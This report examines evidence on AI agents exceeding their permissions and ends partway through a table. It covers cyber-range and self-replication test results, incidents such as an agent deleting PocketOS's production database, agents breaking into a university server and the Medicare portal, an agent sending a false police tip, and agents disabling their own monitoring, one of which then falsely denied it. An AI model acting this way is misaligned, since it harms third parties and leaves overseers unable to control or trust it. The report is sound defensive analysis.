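| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (an industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
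| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Even the lower success rates in the table offer little protection if an agent can try again. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out much longer.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. UK AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly with the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards too, and UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that the results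 therefore do not reflect performance in public deployment.

The missing defenders may be the most important of these conditions, because a security team that is watching has plenty of time to notice something during a 15-hour run. Irregular, the security company that built the tests involved in Anthropic's incidents, also found that a model can get better at attacking without getting much better at evasion. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on individual challenges in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evasion score was 52%, up from 51%.

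Zero Energy also had a misconfigured router, which let the agents reach protected internal services without first compromising the company's outward-facing machines. The results don't show that the models could have broken in from outside, which UK AISI had intended to test. This flaw matters less for a company's own agent, which may start with a connection to internal systems. The coding agent in the running example, for example, can already contact the package mirror.

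Specialists spent five months securing a small network, and a government agency helped review it, but it still had an opening that nobody had planned. Most companies know their networks less well than these specialists knew theirs, so they should not assume that a diagram of what an agent can reach is complete.

Zero Energy also differs from a real company in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. It has no cloud identity provider, which most organisations now use, no real users, and none of the clutter that builds up in an old network, such as orphaned credentials. Zorz adds that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each have improved the results. The test is good evidence that hardening alone may not stop a frontier agent that is trying to get in, but its 100% success rate does not predict the rate in a particular company.

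### Resources and credentials

An agent may need an account, money or a computer to run things on before it can act beyond its permissions. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from UK AISI, was an early attempt to divide the work of acquiring such resources into measurable parts. Its broader subject was self-replication, in which a model makes working copies of itself on other machines. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

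UK AISI tracked progress on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy a model onto a new machine and to keep their access to it.

The RepliBench tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and in a real attempt an agent would have to complete several in a row undetected. If an agent had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, and one failure ended the attempt, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to unprompted.

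For most companies, the early stages matter more than replication itself. An agent that can open an account or rent a server can keep working somewhere its deployer does not control, even if it never copies a model. It can also get around some of the obstacles that kept models from attacking outsiders in the UK simulations.

A more recent paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), tested a longer sequence in one go. Agents had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, extract credentials, and set up a working AI model on the compromised machine, along with a copy of the agent's harness and prompt. The sequence includes the stage that had been hard for models in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Of the previous generation, Opus 4 succeeded in 6% and GPT-5 in none.

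Extracting credentials was one step in the sequence, so Opus 4.6 must have completed that step in at least 81% of attempts. The rate applies only to machines with exploitable flaws of the four kinds the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how often an agent would find a usable credential in an ordinary company.

Air and colleagues also showed that a successful copy can attack another machine and produce further copies. The frontier models in the test installed Qwen, a family of models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves. Further copying would therefore depend on Qwen's success rate, which ranged from 6% to 33% depending on the version. The version that reached 33% ran on a single graphics processor and matched GPT-5.4. A developer who considers only the leading companies' models would overlook that version.

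AI companies' own reports on their newest models tend to summarise such abilities as judgements about thresholds. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, without human intervention, the model can do either of two things:

- develop working exploits for unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened, real-world critical systems
- devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from nothing more than a high-level goal

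UK AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results are mainly evidence about the ability to attack from a high-level goal, because the agents received only an objective and worked out the rest. They are weaker evidence about many real critical systems, because the tests used one simulated network.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model equals or exceeds Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the document, but that Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. UK AISI has not yet published a Zero Energy result for any Claude model, so the two companies' models cannot be compared on it.

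Capability thresholds help a company like OpenAI or Anthropic decide how carefully to release a model. They are less useful to someone deciding whether an agent may read a particular repository, because agents can acquire many capabilities with far less skill than the thresholds describe. A high capability score also does not predict misconduct. Opus 5.5 had such a score, but it never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in UK AISI's simulation.

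### Human approval

An agent can also obtain access by asking someone for it. To measure this properly, researchers would have an agent argue for a particular request to people who are free to refuse it. They would then compare the approval rate with that of people who saw the same request without the agent's arguments. The difference would be the effect of persuasion, which Zero Energy cannot measure because it has no real users.

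Most controlled experiments on persuasion by language models measure changes in opinion. Participants typically rate their agreement with a claim before and after a conversation with a model, and the effect size is the change relative to a control group. A change of several points on such a scale can't be converted into a probability that an engineer will merge a pull request. The engineer can inspect the code and may have to answer for a mistake, which should make them harder to persuade. But a request to merge a small date fix looks routine, and the engineer probably has no prior view for the agent to overcome.

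Anthropic tests a related ability by scoring how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. It tested a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, which is less likely to refuse and so better shows what the model can do. That version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Running a campaign for a large audience is quite different from getting one reviewer's approval, and a simulation cannot show how real people would respond.

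Evidence about how agents persuade people who have not volunteered should remain scarce. The case in which an agent pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code was an accident. At the time, UK AISI gave agents internet access as standard in its cyber tests, but Anthropic notes that UK AISI no longer does so. The change protects outsiders, but it also means that measurements of persuasion will have to come from experiments with consenting participants.

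Anthropic's published approval figures mostly measure whether people notice danger. In its study of paid testers, 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. The study did not test whether an agent could persuade people to ignore the danger. An agent that gave a plausible reason for the command might get approval more often, but the study cannot show by how much.

In Anthropic's usage data, people reject about 3% of individual permission requests. This might mean that users click "allow" without reading, or that nearly all the requests were reasonable. The paid study is easier to interpret because the researchers knew that the command was dangerous and should be refused.

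The refusal rate in that study also fell over a session, which fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. An experiment that gave each person a single prompt would not show this decline, and would make human approval look more reliable than it is over a working day. Approval is also a weaker safeguard when an agent can repeat its request to someone else. If each person independently had a 13.6% chance of refusing, an agent that could ask two people would get at least one approval about 98% of the time.

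People can avoid repeated prompts by approving a category of commands in advance, as many Claude Code users have done. In *From Approval to Abuse* (October 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues reported that untrusted content can lead coding agents to request broader reusable permissions than their task needs. Users aren't asked again about commands that a reusable permission covers, so even a very attentive user has only one chance to notice that it is too broad.

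None of these figures measures how carefully people review code. A company could measure this by planting harmless but clearly wrong changes among its agent's pull requests and counting how many its reviewers catch. Without that count, it has little basis for assuming either that its reviewers are a reliable barrier or that they are as careless as people clicking through prompts.

### From test results to a deployment's assumptions

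The Zero Energy test was more permissive than typical use, so its result does not mean that an agent fixing invoice dates will probably break into production. The agents in the test were told to attack and had no cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's median budget was 73.1 million tokens, more than a company would normally expect a small date fix to use.

Safeguards also make a difference, but the published figures don't apply directly to the running example. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, in which someone tries to get around the model's safeguards and obtain help with an attack, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The user in the running example asks only for correct dates, so if the agent starts probing the package mirror on its own, there is no malicious request for it to refuse.

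The opposite mistake is to treat a failed attempt as a lasting limit. In September 2026, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Less than three months later, UK AISI published results in which the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. The targets were different, so both findings can be correct. But a company that took Irregular's result to mean the model could not get into hardened systems would have been wrong.

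Tests of inclination can go out of date or fail to generalise in the same way. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in one test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. The chance that an agent does harm by breaking into a system is roughly the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it does. That product is zero for GPT-5.6 Sol based on its success rate on Zero Energy, and zero for GPT-6 Astra based on how often it tried in OpenAI's test, but neither result is safe to rely on.

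GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed against a weaker network or with a better harness, since it was one of the models whose agents broke into Hugging Face. GPT-6 Astra might try under different conditions, as it sometimes did in UK AISI's simulation. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The multiplication is still useful because it shows what each kind of evidence is for. Inclination tests help a developer estimate how often an agent may try something. Capability tests help show what would stop the agent if it did try. A permissive test is appropriate for this second purpose because the developer needs to know whether the safeguards would hold, even if the agent would rarely test them.

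The company in the running example should therefore assume that the agent can use any credential it can read, because this takes no special skill. It should also assume that an agent running on a frontier model might get through the package mirror if it tried hard enough, which is another reason to give the mirror no network route to production. The company has no comparable test result for the reviewer, so it would have to measure its own review process.

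These assumptions have to change when the model changes. A company could switch its agent from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and leave every permission, credential and network rule the same. On UK AISI's range, that switch alone raised the success rate from zero to 11 out of 11. New models can also go on sale before outside test results are available. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about two weeks before Constantin reported the findings on 2 December. Customers who adopted it on launch day had to rely on OpenAI's own assessment or assume that it could do at least as much as its predecessor.

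## Reports and surveys from agents in everyday use

UK AISI told its agents on Zero Energy to take over a network, but most people who deploy agents ask for routine work, such as a bug fix or a table of figures. Evidence about agents overstepping in routine work comes from individual cases, developers' monitoring of their own traffic, and data on how organisations set permissions.

Only the first case below affected a customer's own business. The others come mainly from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where agents were doing ordinary tasks during tests, training runs or employees' projects, so "everyday use" describes them less well.

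### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published in April 2026 by its founder, Jer Crane, reports that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored beside it. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the hosting company Railway. The agent was made by Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work on a test copy of the system when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

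The case closely resembles that of the deployment token in the running example. The agent acquired access that nobody had granted it, using a credential that someone had left in a readable file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domain names and hadn't realised that it could also delete data, so even a careful inventory of the company's tokens might have listed it as harmless.

Railway's service made the mistake easy to make. According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, Crane said that the service required no confirmation and did not restrict the token to one environment. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, which lacked reservations and customer signups that its customers needed that weekend. Railway later recovered the data from off-site backups.

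Part of the story comes from the agent itself, which Crane says "confessed in writing". For that reason, a short news item, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, advises readers to be skeptical of the details. The recovery supports the central claim that the data disappeared, but not the agent's explanation of why it acted, which it wrote afterwards in reply to an angry customer's question. The agent may simply have believed that the volume belonged to the test copy.

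### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the behaviour it describes into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the agent's tool for fetching web pages

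Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. It considers them much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July and September, and says they had minimal real-world impact. It does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders can check few of the details.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts several of the examples, including one in which Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis and couldn't reach it. The model found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run its own commands there. It acquired this access during an ordinary research task. Anthropic had considered behavior like that in its hacking evaluations unlikely in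 ordinary use. The university case is far milder than the attacks in those evaluations, but it shows that an agent may exploit a flaw without being told to attack.

In one example, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map directly. In another, during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the required fee.

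Both count as acquired access, although the dashboard case is borderline. A public dashboard often has to send a token to visitors' browsers to display data, and the agency may have unintentionally given this one to everyone. Still, anyone who read about the fee would have known that direct use of the database cost money. An agent can therefore overstep a limit set by an outside organisation even when its deployer has no rule on the subject.

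The link-shortening cases are the mildest of the four categories. In these cases, an agent gets past a limit on its fetch tool by using a shortened link, which forwards to another address. The limit was Anthropic's own, so the failure was in the harness rather than in anyone else's security.

The agent that sent the false police tip did not need to exploit a flaw or use a credential. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the agent came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It wrote in the tip form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although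 the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and sent the tip.

Here the agent used a granted permission outside its intended scope. Whoever wrote the instructions had clearly thought about what could go wrong on a random website and listed five prohibitions. But a false tip to homicide detectives may or may not count as "destructive", and the agent had to interpret the word itself. The ability involved was trivial, so no capability threshold would have given a warning.

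Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but that further analysis may change this view. The police objected that the tip presented fabricated information as if it came from someone who knew about a killing. Both descriptions can be accurate. The agent's motive matters for how Anthropic should train its models, but a detective who spent a day on the tip would have lost that time whatever the motive.

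Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found Claude's tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it. The article also describes a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. The limit on submitting the forms seems to have been explicit, and the agent crossed it using a permission it already had.

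### The Medicare portal

In September 2026 the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Two months later the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from them.

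The agent's task was to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. On 19 June it tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which belongs to a different agency, Services Australia.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access.

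The agent's permission to use the web covered asking the portal for statistics, which anyone may do. The agent acquired a new ability through the flaw, which let it run instructions on the server. Open web access can therefore let a research agent do more than the permission suggests, and the company that deploys the agent can't list this extra access in advance because it depends on flaws in websites the agent hasn't visited yet.

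After the first refusal, the agent could have reported that the data it wanted wasn't public, which would have been a useful answer to a question about medical spending. Instead it tried another source. That was reasonable, and a human researcher would probably have done the same. The agent overstepped only when it broke into the second source.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The agency appears to have learned of the breach only from that email.

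Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised. The number of victims in this case is uncertain until someone confirms or rules out those intrusions.

### OpenAI's series of published cases

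In September, OpenAI began publishing cases of misconduct under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first batch, which contained six cases. In one of them, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". Whether the agent acquired anything by doing so depends on whether it already had permission to edit the text that contained the obligation.

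By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The total includes only cases that OpenAI found and decided to publish, and it doesn't measure how often they occur. Cases can also differ in size. The Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, counts as one case, and so would one agent editing one file.

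ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do so, and one of them then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

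These look like cases of the first gap. The agents seem to have had enough access to change the monitoring, but it was unclear whether their instructions covered the change. Someone who tells an agent to clear whatever is holding up a job, for instance, is probably not thinking of the monitor. Over-persistence explains the change better than it explains the denial, though an agent can also misdescribe its own work by mistake.

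Someone will notice if an agent deletes a database, but when an agent weakens a monitor, the developer is less likely to notice whatever it does next. Any count based on that monitor will therefore be too low.

### What a small rate means

Developers also count how often their models overstep across large volumes of work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The rate of permission escalation involving subagents, which are agents that another agent starts for part of a job, was also below 0.01%. Unauthorized data transfers and clearly dishonest behaviour were each below 0.0002%.

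A completion is a single response from the model. An agent typically produces one each time it chooses its next tool call, so a long task can contain hundreds. If a company's agents produced a million completions a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 circumventions a day. The published figures are upper limits, and the true rates could be much lower.

The rate per task can be far higher than the rate per completion. Suppose a task takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction. The chance of at least one circumvention is then

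1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

The chance would be about 16% for a task of 1,800 completions, which is roughly the number of actions Claude Opus 4.7 took before it found and attacked a real company.

However, overstepping isn't really independent from one completion to the next, because an agent that has started working around a restriction tends to continue. A single Mythos 5 run, for example, accounted for most of the 19 out-of-scope actions UK AISI reported. If each offending task contained ten circumventions, the 2% would fall to about 0.2%. A rate per completion doesn't show whether many tasks had one circumvention each or a few tasks had many, and a developer would respond differently to each case.

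The table below converts some published figures into events per million. OpenAI's figure, mentioned earlier, is for reasoning that treats a real situation as simulated.

| What the developer counted | Denominator | Events per million |
|---|---|---|
| Circumventing a restriction (Mythos Preview) | Completions | Under 100 |
| Unauthorized data transfer (Mythos Preview) | Completions | Under 2 |
| Reasoning that a situation is simulated (OpenAI) | Internal deployment traffic | 7,600 |
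| Break-ins at outside organisations (Anthropic) | Transcripts scanned | About 0.008 |

These rows can't be ranked against one another. OpenAI counted a line of reasoning, which may not lead to any action, while Anthropic's last figure counts only severe incidents. The denominators also use different units, and one transcript can contain thousands of completions.

The incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted, even when the incidents are the same. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for break-ins, whose results work out to one incident in 47,000 transcripts and one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower mainly because the wider search added transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely.

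The same effect helps explain why tests produce much higher rates than monitoring does. According to the summary of the Mythos Preview card, the model behaved destructively in 18–25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had supplied the beginning of the model's output, which can push a model towards bad behaviour. In most ordinary completions, the agent has no reason to overstep. If one completion in 2,000 gave the model a real opportunity to overstep and it did so 20% of the time, the overall rate would be 0.01%. A company whose agents often run into missing permissions would have more such opportunities and should expect a higher rate than the developer's average.

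Definitions can change the results just as much. Under some papers' definitions, an agent that picks a more powerful tool than it needs has committed privilege escalation. A monitor that flags only deliberate attempts to gain forbidden access would flag almost none of these choices.

Anthropic has reported that, in recent internal evaluations that used its sandbox tooling, automated monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden external resources. How low an escape rate this implies depends on the number of runs. If an evaluator sees no escapes in *n* runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 1% for 300 runs and 0.001% for 300,000. This calculation assumes that escapes are independent and that the monitor catches all of them.

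In the same review, Anthropic found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. A developer could therefore have no sandbox escapes even if its agents regularly used access that nobody meant to give them.

### Permission settings and survey answers

The figures given earlier for Claude Code users' standing rules and for tool servers without authentication show how wide the first gap is in practice. Anthropic published the standing-rules figure while arguing for its action classifier, so it had an interest in showing that manual permissions work badly. Neither figure measures how often agents misused the access.

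A survey that asks organisations whether their agents have ever reached something they shouldn't have can count only the cases they noticed. Before April 2026, PocketOS would have described its token as a tool for managing domain names. Services Australia could honestly have answered in July that no AI agent had broken into its systems. If 20% of organisations had experienced such an event and a quarter of those had noticed, only 5% would report one, even if all of them answered honestly.

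A broadly worded survey question can raise the reported figure. If "unintended access" includes an agent opening one irrelevant file, almost any organisation with agents could say yes. A narrower reading might exclude the false police tip, because the form was open to the public. A vendor that sells access controls for agents benefits from a high figure and can get one by asking a broad question, without misreporting anything. An independent survey removes that incentive, but respondents still can't report what they never detected.

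The percentage of organisations reporting incidents in a survey is also a poor measure of how often individual agents cause them. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance per year of causing an incident that someone notices. A company with ten agents would then have about a 1% chance of reporting an incident that year, and a company with 1,000 agents would have about a 63% chance. The percentage of organisations reporting incidents will rise as companies deploy more agents, even if the agents' behaviour doesn't change.

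### Which cases become public

Companies that search their records and publish the results look worse than companies that do neither. Most of the cases here come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the staff, stored transcripts and models to review a very large number of runs. An ordinary company may not even keep its agents' transcripts. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, called Anthropic's voluntary disclosure encouraging but said it underscored the need for credible third-party verification.

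Incidents outside the developers' own companies are most likely to become public when they cause visible damage. Crane knew something had gone wrong because his customers' reservations were missing. If the agent had used the same token to read the database and then finished its task, PocketOS might never have found out. The public record of these incidents therefore probably overstates the share of deletions and understates unnoticed access to data.

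Delays distort the record too. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach. Cases from the autumn of 2026 may still be undiscovered, so fewer published cases from those months would not be good evidence of improvement.

Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That should reduce cases like the police tip, regardless of the models' tendencies. Customers' agents will keep their internet access, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not been searching most of those agents' transcripts.

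## Least-privilege practice and how well it has been tested

Most companies can't search millions of transcripts for misconduct, but they can decide what access their agents start with. Since 2025, cloud vendors, standards bodies and national cybersecurity agencies have published a lot of advice on this, most of which adapts the old principle of least privilege to agents. Few published tests show how well the advice works.

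### How current guidance limits an agent

Least-privilege practice usually starts with a separate identity for each agent. An agent that works under an employee's account has all of that employee's access, and nobody can tell the two apart in the logs. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity with a named owner and a written purpose, and warns that revoking a secret is slow and incomplete when several agents share it. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also calls for a registry of approved agents. The company deploying the agents regularly checks the registry against those that are running, and its systems refuse any agent or key that isn't listed.

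The company then gives each identity a role. Microsoft advises building roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as "create a draft ticket", rather than around teams or organisation charts. In the running example, the role would be "propose changes to the invoice code", much narrower than "developer".

Reading and writing belong in separate roles. An agent that both looks for problems and fixes them would hold the writing role only while fixing something. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests splitting the work among a "Reader", an "Actuator" that takes actions, and an "Orchestrator", with expiring delegations between them. Under this split, an agent that reads a planted instruction can't act on it directly, although it could still pass a misleading summary to the agent that can.

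The next limit is on tools. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers to give an agent as few tools as possible, each with as few functions as possible. According to OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an agent that doesn't need to fetch web pages shouldn't have a tool for it. An agent's access also depends on the account each tool uses. In one of OWASP's examples, a tool meant to read the current user's documents connects through an account that can open everyone's. Anyone who checked only the list of tools would miss this broader access.

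Credentials should expire quickly. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and cover only the task at hand. Short lifetimes protect far more against forgotten credentials than against immediate misuse. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found a token in an unrelated file, and a short-lived token would probably have expired long before then. The deletion itself took nine seconds, well within a 15-minute lifetime.

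AWS also suggests tying a credential to conditions, such as a time window or an approved network, so that a thief who copies it to a machine elsewhere can't use it. This helps less against a company's own agent, which may meet every condition if it finds the credential in a file and uses it from inside the company's network.

The company also blocks connections out of the agent's environment by default and allows a short list of destinations. The Australian Signals Directorate includes outbound network access, system resets and the deletion of critical records among the actions that a person should approve.

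All of these limits fail if the agent can edit them, so the agencies also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. AWS describes enforcing this with a permission boundary, which caps what a role can do even if someone later rewrites the role's policies. An agent that managed to add "deploy" to its own role would still be unable to deploy if the boundary didn't allow it.

Systems should check permissions at every call. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent that sorts customer support tickets receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that first decision. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent can still use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check. Microsoft likewise recommends that each downstream system verify the agent's role itself, because a system that relies on an earlier one to have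 done so becomes the most vulnerable.

Nobody can predict everything an agent will need, so the guidance recommends just-in-time access, in which the agent keeps a minimal role and receives extra rights only for the step that requires them. Someone must still make the difficult judgement about which rights to grant, but they make it during the task, when they know more about what the agent is trying to do. If an automated workflow grants every request, the agent in effect permanently has every permission it can request, with a short delay.

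### How permissions accumulate

When an agent hits an access error, people often widen its role until the error disappears. AWS lists this as a common mistake when nobody investigates whether the agent should have that access.

Suppose the invoice agent can't read a shared date library, and an engineer gives it read access to every repository because that role already exists. A week later, a test fails because the agent can't write to a test database, so an engineer gives it write access to the whole database server. Then it can't restart a preview of the website, so someone makes it an operator of the cluster that runs the preview. Each grant solves a real problem, but the agent keeps all three permissions after the tickets are closed, and each is broader than its ticket required.

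Ordinary work reveals missing permissions, because they cause errors that people want fixed, but it doesn't reveal unnecessary ones. Access therefore grows unless someone deliberately removes it or it expires.

The permissions also combine. Ten grants make 45 pairs, and an engineer who approves the tenth is unlikely to consider how it interacts with the other nine. Microsoft recommends tools that analyze an agent's permissions together.

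Granting permissions in response to access errors is riskier with agents than with conventional software, because a blocked agent tries other routes and each refused attempt leaves an error in the log. An engineer who grants whatever the agent was refused is basing the access policy on the agent's guesses.

AWS offers a tool that drafts a narrower policy from records of the permissions a role has used, and advises reviewing permissions every quarter. The tool should be good at finding unused access, but it would keep any permission that the agent had used outside its intended scope. If an agent had cancelled another team's job, as in Kanchi's example, the new policy would still allow it to do so. A quarterly review can also leave an unnecessary permission in place for three months, which is a good reason to give every extra grant an expiry date when it is made.

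Tight limits may leave an agent unable to finish its task, and impossible tasks seem to make overstepping more likely. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop by default in uncertain cases and refer the problem to a person. A company that narrows its agents' permissions should probably state that option in the instructions from the start, because a similar option worked best early in Anthropic's experiment.

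### Where the documents agree

Advice from the national agencies and the vendors is ready to use, while the US standards institute NIST is still working out what to recommend. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, and NIST now plans a demonstration project. Separately, NIST has proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to single-agent and multi-agent systems.

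In December, OWASP (2025) published a separate list of the ten main risks for agents. The list introduced "least agency", which the identity company Auth0 explains as limiting both an agent's access and how freely it may act on that access without checking back. Two agents with identical permissions can pose different risks if one works alone overnight and the other stops for approval before each change.

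| Guidance | Status | Main limits on granted access | Coverage of acquired access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Official advice | Own identity, minimal role, expiring credentials, approved tools | Broad: tests for unexpected abilities and for getting past safeguards |
| Microsoft | Vendor advice | Own identity, task-based roles, separate reading and writing | Partial: combined permissions |
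| AWS | Vendor advice | Minimal role, credentials of 15–60 minutes | Partial: a ceiling on self-granted rights, conditions on leaked credentials |
| OWASP | Industry lists of risks | Fewest tools, functions and permissions; limited autonomy | Partial: unsafe combinations of tools, abuse of identities and privileges |
| NIST | In preparation | Existing identity and authorization standards | Not yet settled |

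Microsoft, AWS, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners agree that an agent should have its own identity, no more access than its task needs, and as little permanent access as possible. They disagree most clearly about which work to give agents. The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while Microsoft and AWS set no such limit. The agencies' rule might exclude a coding agent whose changes could reach production after one careless review, although companies use agents for this kind of work every day.

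The agencies also go furthest on access that an agent might acquire. They advise developers to probe for unexpected abilities, for instance by having the agent attempt a task many times and examining the best attempt. They want organisations to check regularly whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human approval and barriers to communication. They also recommend repeating evaluations with different tools, models and resources. A company that followed this advice would be running, on its own systems, a small version of the capability tests described earlier.

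The other documents cover particular routes. OWASP's list for agents includes unsafe chaining of legitimate tools, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. The AWS ceiling stops an agent from raising its own privileges, and Microsoft's advice on combined permissions covers access that looks harmless individually. In the running example, the two technical routes to production are stray tokens in the company's files and the connections available to its package mirror. Neither vendor's page recommends checking for these.

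Microsoft, AWS and the agencies support their advice with reasoning and scenarios, but give no measurements of how much each safeguard reduces harm. The reasoning is mostly sound, and much of it comes from long experience with conventional software. But the Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that the limits of current evaluations can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. A company can check that it has adopted the safeguards more easily than it can check that they work.

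### The coding agent before and after

The table applies the published measures to the agent that has to fix how invoices display dates. "Reachable" means that the agent could acquire the ability to perform the action.

| Action | Intended? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose changes to the invoice-date code | Yes | Granted | Granted |
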